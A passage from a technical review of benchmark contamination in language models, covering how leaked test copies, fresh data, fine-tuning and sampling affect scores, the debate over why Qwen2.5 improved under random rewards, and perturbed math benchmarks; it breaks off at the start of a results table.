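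Almost all the models that trained on a single copy had a loss below 3.594, the floor of the curve fitted to clean models. If that curve holds for models of any size, one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited training on the clean data could. However, the team fitted the curve to five model sizes covering a hundredfold range of computation, and Llama 3.1 8B used about 50,000 times as much as the largest of them. A clean model on that scale would very likely give the next token of a worked solution more than a 2.7% chance, which is equivalent to a loss below 3.594, so the floor is probably too high. It is safer to conclude that one copy measurably lowers the loss but hardly changes the score.

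### Why multiple-choice tests need fewer copies

Small doses have much larger effects on multiple-choice tests. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, also on 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the data, repeating some more often than others, and kept 10,000 questions out as a control. Accuracy was as follows (in %):

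| Model size | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 to 16 points, while even 10 copies barely changed the MATH scores in the other experiment. The format probably explains most of the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few others, so a faint memory can be enough. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of tokens, which is too long to reproduce from a faint memory.

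Larger models gain more from the same number of copies of the test questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. In the table, the larger models also had more training data, which offset some of this effect, and the gain from four copies was no greater at 1.6 billion parameters than at 774 million.

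The same pattern appears in models of 8 billion parameters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted test items up to 256 times. In the 100-billion-token runs, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. Memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies in the 500-billion-token runs, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorise items than the 1-billion-parameter models. Exposure mostly didn't raise accuracy on unseen questions from the same tests, and it lowered accuracy on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

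The best evidence for longer outputs at this scale comes from translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation tests into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They measured BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference. Copies containing both the original sentence and its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points, and its average gain was 2.5 times the smaller model's. Even one copy had an effect. However, BLEU gives partial credit for remembering half a sentence, whereas half a MATH solution usually earns nothing.

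### How fresh data dilutes the effect

A model can lose what it memorised if it keeps training on new text. Bordt and colleagues contaminated a 124-million-parameter model early in training, then trained it on clean data. After training on five times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model had lost its advantage from contamination, even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so the new text seems to matter as well as the extra training.

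A larger model, OLMo-7B, gained an average of 17 points in accuracy when four benchmarks were inserted four times each into the later part of its pretraining. After 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about 2 points. Two of the four benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that slightly shrinks all of a model's parameters at every training step. The shrinkage compounds. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of a parameter's previous value, so after 100,000 steps only 5% of an early update remains. Bordt and colleagues' small model forgot even faster than this calculation predicts. Applying the calculation to published training settings, they estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They did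 not test this on Llama, and an early update can still affect a model indirectly by changing what it learns later.

Schaeffer and colleagues found dilution on MATH even with weight decay set to zero. They trained models on up to 16 times the usual amount of data, keeping the number of copies fixed. The extra data lowered the test loss of lightly contaminated models and raised that of heavily contaminated ones. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model, but at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter model. That single copy had probably lowered the larger model's loss more, so dilution could raise it more.

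The effect also depends on when in training the exposure happens. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model did not retain test items from the first quarter of training, but memorised items from the last quarter better than items spread throughout. Both Kocyigit and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effects when copies were spread throughout training. All three groups found that the effects of early exposure fade the most.

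Forgetting therefore offers little protection against contamination when a model trains on mathematics last, as Qwen2.5-Math did. This may help explain why it reproduces more of MATH-500 from memory than Qwen2.5-7B does.

### Fine-tuning can help or hurt

Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training set. This lowered the test loss of models that had already seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss of models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were thus learning something general while forgetting the test solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test loss. A fall in a benchmark score after fine-tuning could therefore be a sign of contamination and need not mean that the model got worse at mathematics.

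The effect of light contamination can also reappear after it seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models (up to 4 billion parameters) for 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, most of the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the clean ones. This is compatible with the MATH result, where fine-tuning also helped lightly contaminated models.

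The lead is small, though, given the size of the tests. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models near 50% accuracy is about 4 points, before counting variation between training runs. The direction of the difference is more convincing than any single figure because it recurs across models and on both tests. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning raised a contaminated Qwen2.5 model's scores and made the contamination harder to detect.

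### Why long answers and random sampling weaken recall

To recite a solution, a model has to produce the memorised token at every step. If each sampled token has a 0.99 chance of being the memorised one, the chance of reciting 100 tokens is 0.99^100, or 37%, and the chance of reciting 400 is 0.99^400, or 2%. Length matters much less with greedy decoding, because the model will recite the whole solution as long as the memorised token is always the most probable one.

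Temperatures between 0 and 1 make the most probable token more likely. If the memorised token has a 99% chance and a single rival has 1%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the 99% to 99.99%. The model would then reproduce 400 memorised tokens without an error 96% of the time. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' observation that scores stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy about 40-fold, to the level of uncontaminated models. For those trained on 10 copies or fewer, it only halved an already tiny score.

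The same rise in temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, it cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

A model often becomes more certain as a familiar text goes on, so the chance per token isn't really constant. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token *t* as roughly E + A·*t*^(−α), where E, A and α here describe a single model. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens:

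P(*T*) ≈ exp[−E(*T* − 1) − A(*T*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

If E is clearly above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length, as in the 0.99 example. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls towards zero more slowly. If α is above 1, the model's certainty rises so quickly that extra length barely lowers the chance. With E = 0, A = 0.5 and α = 2, for example, the model would finish an extremely long solution about 61% of the time.

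The formula gives the chance of an exact recitation, but a capable model can depart from the memorised wording and still reach the answer, as Qwen2.5-7B did on the AIME 2024 problem where it got one coefficient wrong. A higher temperature would probably reduce such a model's scores much less than 40-fold, and some of the reduction would come from added reasoning errors.

### Estimating the effect in larger models

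Pretraining a large model twice is expensive, so most experiments on larger models expose them to test questions after pretraining. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, using 2,048 groups of database and Python tasks. Each task shows a key and four possible values, and a private list determines which value is correct. A model can't work out the correct value by reasoning, so one that hasn't seen the list should score 25%.

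For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the original model. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, with each answer appearing 64 times. Every task therefore had a score with exposure and a score without it, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the result.

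| Model and task type | Accuracy without exposure (%) | Accuracy with exposure (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

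All twelve gains were statistically significant at the 95% level. The design gives good evidence that exposure caused them, but their size is a poor guide to the effect on ordinary benchmarks. Singh used the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength and chose the strength and temperature separately for each model and task type. Other settings could give quite different gains. The reworded tasks were also an easier test of transfer than the reworded MATH problems, because they kept the same key and a model could still use it to look up the memorised answer.

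Fine-tuning on real benchmarks can have larger effects. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed published results from 74 Llama 2 7B models with known exposure. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on paraphrased questions from accuracy on the originals, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. The remaining gap averaged 6 points after one pass through the test set and 23 points with more aggressive training. It was about zero for two models trained only on legitimate data. The gap measures only the advantage tied to the original wording, so it can miss contamination altogether. It was −9 points for models that had trained on the paraphrases.

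*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports the largest deliberate contamination of a whole model. The developers added benchmark test sets to the last stage of training. The contaminated 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% on MMLU, compared with 52.0% for a version trained without the test sets. At 24 billion parameters, the scores were 79.8% and 52.2%. The contaminated models still fell well short of perfect scores, perhaps because the ordinary text in the mix limited memorisation. The 8-billion model also gained up to 17 points on CareQA, a healthcare test that the developers had left out of the added data, so not all of the improvement came from recalling particular questions, although the versions also differed in other training data.

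### What carries over to models of 7 billion parameters and more

The general patterns from small models hold reasonably well. More copies of the test questions raise scores further, fresh data weakens the effect, and larger models memorise from fewer copies, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

The threshold of about 100 copies does not apply to Qwen2.5-7B, which trained on 18 trillion tokens. The same share of its data would be about 260,000 copies of the MATH test set. The training data probably did not hold that many, yet the model can recite some of the questions. Either larger models need a much smaller share, or Qwen's copies were concentrated late in training.

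The size of the gain doesn't apply to more capable models either, because the small models started near zero on MATH and a more capable model has less room to improve. Rewording the questions may also remove less of the advantage in a larger model, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on semantic duplicates can raise scores too.

None of these experiments involved pretraining a model of 7 billion parameters or more on data containing a known number of copies of a mathematics test, so how many points Qwen2.5 gained from leaked questions remains unknown.

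## Why did Qwen2.5 improve when its rewards were random?

Contamination became an urgent question for reinforcement learning in June 2025, when Shao, Li and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and Olmo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

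A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned. Researchers have suggested that it came from leaked answers, a habit of reasoning in code, recovery from an unsuitable prompt format, or a general fit between the model and the task. The training algorithm also matters, because it determines how random rewards can change a model.

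### The experiment

Shao and colleagues trained the model for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. They repeated the run with different rules for giving a reward of 1 instead of 0:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
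| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box, the notation the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

*Spurious Rewards* suggests two reasons why rewarding incorrect answers helped. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. An attempt also had to end in a readable answer to get any reward, so the training partly rewarded correct formatting.

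Rewarding answers with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, rather than 0.5, still eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero left the score unchanged, as expected. At 0.001, about 98% of problems gave no training signal because none of their 16 attempts was rewarded.

The effect of random rewards was clearest in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The Olmo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

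### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to increase the average of this quantity over many questions:

J(θ) = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ { min[*r*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(*r*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ] − β*D* }

- *G* is the number of attempts at a question, and |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt *i*.
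- *r*ᵢₜ is the current probability of token *t* in attempt *i*, divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt.
- *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i*: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The value of ε here is 0.2.
- *D* measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for this. Shao and colleagues set β to zero.

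If three of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO then gives every token in a correct attempt an advantage of 1.29 and every token in a wrong attempt an advantage of −0.77.

When most attempts are correct, most random rewards go to correct attempts, but this doesn't explain the improvement. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a correct attempt is as likely to have a negative advantage as a positive one. Without clipping, the average update under random rewards is zero, and individual updates move the model in no consistent direction.

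### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Clipping changes this because it limits updates on one side only. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value if the advantage is negative.

If a token's old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Between these limits, random upward and downward pushes cancel out on average. Its probability can still drift past a limit, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Above 0.6, positive advantages no longer have any effect but negative ones do, so the average push is downwards. Below 0.4, the average push is upwards. Clipping therefore tends to bring the token back towards its old probability.

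A token with an old probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token never reaches its upper limit and never gets an average push downwards. It gets an average push upwards if its probability falls below 0.68. Every token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can likewise be pushed upwards on average but not downwards.

In this experiment, training updated the model eight times on each batch of attempts. The model then wrote new attempts, which reset the old probabilities. If a token's probability had drifted from 0.85 to 0.95, its new lower limit would be 0.76. Clipping would limit a large fall but not a rise, so likely tokens could become more likely over many batches.

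Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama and got similar results. They use the same example to argue that training keeps raising the probability of likely tokens. The formula does not fully support this, because the average push is zero whenever the token's probability is between 0.68 and 1. The bias can only come from the rare tokens that fall below the lower limit.

Clipping also restricts unlikely tokens more in absolute terms. With the same ε, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects the result to an earlier finding that this upper limit reduces a model's exploration of new responses. Such a bias reinforces what a model already tends to do, which raises its score only if those tendencies lead to correct answers.

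### Whether clipping explains the gain

When Shao and colleagues trained with clipping, the average token probability rose and the model gained about 21 points. They then removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable improvement. Two of the three allowed only one update per batch, so those runs had an eighth as many updates and less opportunity to change. In the third, they switched clipping off, and the results varied widely between random seeds, with some runs reaching high scores. They originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping bias as the explanation.

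Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and its predecessor PPO. GRPO still favoured options that were more likely at the start when they tested it on a simple choice problem without a language model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found about clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and almost the same settings, but a different prompt. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

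That calculation does not rule out an effect of clipping, because it compares typical sizes rather than averages. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal is noise that averages out, while even a small bias accumulates. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise, in a constant direction, would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 290, updates, and a 300-step run has about 2,400 updates. Both groups also saw gains in some runs without clipping, which is better evidence that the gain doesn't require it.

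Chen and colleagues propose instead that misdirected rewards harm stronger models less. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, correct rewards would give those attempts a combined signal of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards remove all of this signal on average, however strong the model is. With 12 correct attempts out of 16, for example, the signal is 3 and the expected reduction is also 3. The reduction varies less when nearly all attempts are correct, which may explain why stronger models have smoother training curves, but it doesn't explain why their scores rise.

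They also report gains in a Llama model, and conclude that contamination is not the cause. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping, so random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family. But this is weak evidence against contamination, because DeepSeek trained the model to imitate R1, and Chen and colleagues say that both R1 and the original Llama show contamination on MATH-500.

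### How much a different prompt achieves

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have had a lot of room to improve because its starting score was misleadingly low. The table compares its MATH-500 scores before and after training. The score without a chat template comes from Wu and colleagues, and the rest come from Shao and colleagues.

| Condition | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Official prompt, no training | 49.4 |
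| Official prompt, answer must begin "Let's solve this using Python", no training | 64.4 |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text before the question, no training | 68.8 |
| Official prompt, after training with random rewards | 70.8 |
| No chat template, no training | 72.2 |
| Official prompt, after training with correct rewards | 78.5 |

Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% with the official template, so removing it added 21.6 points, almost the same as the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Compared with the 72.2% baseline without the template, random rewards gave no improvement and correct rewards added about 6 points rather than 29. These comparisons are accurate to a few points at best, because of sampling error and because the two groups used different test settings.

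The official prompt evidently made the model worse at solving problems, and unreadable answers explain only part of the low starting score. The marking program could read 78.9% of the answers written with the official prompt and 84.1% of those written after the Latin text. This gap of about 5 points is too small to explain the 19-point difference in accuracy.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had measured their gains against base-model scores that were too low. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their critique objected that a better testing method might raise the scores before and after training equally, leaving the gain unchanged. This seems unlikely for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because a better prompt raised its starting score more than its final one. When Shao and colleagues trained the model with three different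 prompts, it started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but ended at similar scores.

Recovery from a poor prompt is therefore the best-supported explanation for the size of the gain, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches about 70% without training. The model could be solving the problems, recalling them, or doing both, and a better-suited prompt would help in every case.

### A habit of reasoning in code

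Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and predicted the code's output without running it. In one example, which asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a short program, gave its output as 10.816653826391969, and then correctly simplified the answer to 3√13.

Qwen2.5's answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Across the rewards that changed how the model reasoned, 58.3% of the gain came from questions on which it switched from plain language to code.

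This correlation could arise because the model uses code on problems that suit code, so the researchers also encouraged code directly. Requiring each answer to begin with a sentence about Python raised the model's accuracy by 15 points. The same requirement lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but was more accurate without it. Almost all of its gain from training came from questions on which it stopped using code.

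Code explains only part of the improvement. When answers had to contain no Python to earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for incorrect answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped, which suggests that training can improve several useful habits at once.

The code explanation also overlaps with contamination, since the model may have learned to reason in code from worked solutions to benchmark problems. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions. It could not have done this by reciting memorised answers, but it could have applied a memorised method to the new numbers.

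### Fit between model and task

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes a more general explanation, that surprising results such as gains from spurious rewards depend on how well the model already fits the task. It calls this fit model–task alignment and measures it by Pass@k on the task before training.

Pass@k shows how much a model could gain by becoming more consistent. If it solves a problem on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. Training that makes the successful approach more common could raise the model's single-attempt score a lot without teaching it any mathematics.

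This account may predict where the effect occurs, but we can't use it to determine whether contamination is responsible. A model that has memorised an answer will produce it in at least some of its attempts, so contamination also raises Pass@k. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test random rewards on new problems where the model already has a high Pass@k. If the rewards helped there too, the effect would not require leaked answers.

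### The case for recalled answers

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen2.5 retrieve benchmark answers it has already memorised. Their partial-prompt results show that it memorised many of the questions. In their account, the model already assigns high probabilities to the tokens of a correct MATH-500 answer, except for those that put it in the required format. Training teaches the format, clipping favours the likely tokens, and the model then produces the memorised answer.

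The AIME results fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. If training had only fixed a problem with the prompt, it should have helped on both contests.

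However, a gain of 10 points on AIME is only about three problems, and the two exams may differ in difficulty. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems are less like the material the model learned in pretraining. This could mean that the model had not been trained on those particular problems, or that it had learned fewer of the techniques they require.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training. On MATH-500, the two sets of answers had a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones. On new arithmetic problems, the similarity was between 0.19 and 0.28. The higher similarity on MATH-500 means only that training changed those answers less. Wu and colleagues take it as a sign of recall, but two worked solutions to a word problem may share much more wording than two long calculations whose numbers differ.

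### Random rewards on new arithmetic problems

Those arithmetic problems came from RandomCalculation, which Wu and colleagues created to test Qwen2.5 on material it could not have seen. Their program takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

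45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its value is about 8586.000365.

A model will rarely get every decimal right, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be given. Wu and colleagues used a continuous reward instead. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the correct one and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

*R* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + δ), 1)

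The middle term penalises the absolute error, and the last term penalises the relative error. In the example above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998. Answers of 8587 and 8600 both get about 0.50, and an answer of 0 gets no reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the average validation reward rose steadily and passed the average the model had achieved before this training, counting only the best of its 16 attempts at each problem. With random rewards, training was unstable. Any improvement on the five-step problems was small and largely disappeared on the ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour worse answers, made performance collapse.

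Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best-of-16 level even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards made it worse, so Qwen2.5 seems to be better at this kind of arithmetic. But Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's gain on MATH-500 to contamination. They conclude that mathematical strength can't explain the gain, because random rewards should then have helped on RandomCalculation too.

The experiment does show that random rewards don't improve Qwen2.5 on every mathematical task. The conclusion about contamination is less secure, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more ways than exposure:

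- **The type of problem.** MATH-500 asks the model to find a method and usually has a short answer. RandomCalculation states the method in full and tests whether the model can carry it out precisely. Writing code to organise a solution may help much less.
- **The score.** On MATH-500, an answer is right or wrong. On RandomCalculation, an answer that is off by 14 can earn half the reward, so changes in the two scores aren't directly comparable.
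- **The model's confidence.** Wu and colleagues report that a typical token probability is about 0.5 on the ten-step problems, where clipping works in both directions. On MATH-500, probabilities are higher. Memorisation can make a model confident, but so can an easy problem.

The last difference is the most important because, under the clipping argument, the same results would appear if Qwen2.5 simply found MATH-500 easier. The collapse under inverted rewards doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, since training a model to give worse answers should harm it on any task. A stronger test would use new competition problems marked in the same way as MATH-500 and matched to it in the model's starting accuracy and confidence.

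### What changes inside the model

Yan and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for signs of recall in the model's internal calculations by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on spurious rewards.

They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. It equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, the average of −ln *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and about 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9.

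Over 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers together, so the model was getting worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and Olmo 2, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues call the pattern in Qwen a "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as a shift from reasoning to memory.

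At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A model that answers more questions correctly will usually give the correct answers higher probabilities, whether it recalls them or works them out. GRPO also trains the model only on the text it writes, not on the questions, so it can get worse at predicting the questions. The contrast with LiveMathBench is more suggestive, but the model improved very little on that benchmark.

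The researchers used activation patching to find where the change took place. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing numbers called activations. Patching copies activations from one model into another at a chosen layer while the second model answers a question. If copying the trained model's activations makes the base model answer correctly, those activations must contain something that matters for the answer.

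Patching worked better in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which many researchers think store factual knowledge, than in the attention parts, which move information between tokens. Patching any layer from the early ones up to layer 20 restored much of the accuracy, but the effect abruptly disappeared at layer 21. Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18–20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the result. Patching alone doesn't single out those three layers, but other measurements pointed to them. For example, the internal states for questions the researchers classed as leaked diverged fastest there from those for other questions.

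They found no similar pattern in Llama. Spurious rewards had not improved Llama, so patching had no gain to restore, which limits what the comparison can show.

Yan and colleagues then returned the feed-forward weights in layers 18–20 to their values before training, which cut accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. Doing the same to layers 21–22 lowered accuracy by 6 points. Neither change affected accuracy on LiveMathBench.

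In another test, the researchers scaled the activity of ten neurons in a single layer. At layer 18, weakening the neurons lowered the score on the contaminated benchmark by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Scaling again had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that the neurons influence the contaminated benchmark score. However, the selection method favoured neurons associated with the words of the correct answer, and strengthening such neurons might raise the score even if the model had worked the answer out rather than memorised it.

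The main weakness of the study is that it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question could meet this definition without having been in the training data, for example if the model first got it wrong because of an unsuitable prompt. In the weight-resetting experiment, the base model correctly answered 78% of the MATH-500 questions classed as leaked, although by definition it should have failed on all of them. The test settings presumably differed, which suggests that many of these questions were within the base model's ability.

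In the most selective test of this mechanism, Yan and colleagues trained a detector on activity in layer 19 and weakened 50 neurons only when it flagged a question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered correctly only after training, and none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems. The intervention made the model fail on 19 of the 128 questions, so the test directly links only about 15% of the gains to the mechanism. More of the gains could depend on memory, since the intervention only halved the activity of those neurons. However, the test does not prove that the model recalled even those 19 answers.

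### Consequences for research on training methods

The cause is uncertain, but the problem still matters in practice because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues re-examined two of these methods on ten models. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and one-shot reinforcement learning trains it on a single problem. Both methods consistently improved Qwen2.5 models but, with few exceptions, did not help Llama or Olmo 2.

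They recommend testing new methods on several model families and comparing them with random and format rewards. By this standard, a 20-point gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score doesn't show that a method works better than random rewards. The comparison also needs a well-chosen prompt, because the untrained model can gain as much when its chat template is removed. Researchers can also start from the fully open Olmo 3, whose training data they can check for the test questions.

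## Do models do worse when problems are changed or kept private?

A model that recalls answers should do worse when a problem differs from the one it was trained on. Researchers can therefore look for memorisation without access to the training data, by comparing scores. They either alter public problems so that the remembered answers become wrong, or use problems that nobody has published. With either method, scores may also drop because the new problems are harder.

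*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) describes two early benchmarks that use new or altered problems, both from 2024. GSM1k consists of new questions that match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and models scored lower on it than on GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic generates variants of GSM8K questions, and its developers argued that models may be matching their training data instead of reasoning.

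### How researchers alter a problem

In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, making two versions of each. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved by the same method, usually because only the numbers changed. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different method.

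In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and in 10 of them the seats are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two. This happens in 20 of the 720 ordered choices of three people, so the answer is 1/36.

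Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "three people in a row" and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in 10 of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute three of the 10 failures to memorisation. Someone who had never seen the original problem could make the same mistake, so a single wrong answer of this kind is weak evidence of memorisation.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turns contest problems into templates. One problem is to find the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1. The region is four squares of area 2, so the answer is 8. The template replaces each 1 with a variable *a*, and the area becomes 8*a*². A model that has only memorised the answer 8 will fail when *a* is 2, because the area is then 32.

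### Simple changes cost little on MATH's test problems

Of the 279 problems in *MATH-Perturb*, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately use, and 115 from its test set. The table gives accuracy (in %) for six of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple change | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple change | All problems, hard change |
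|---|---|---|---|---|---|
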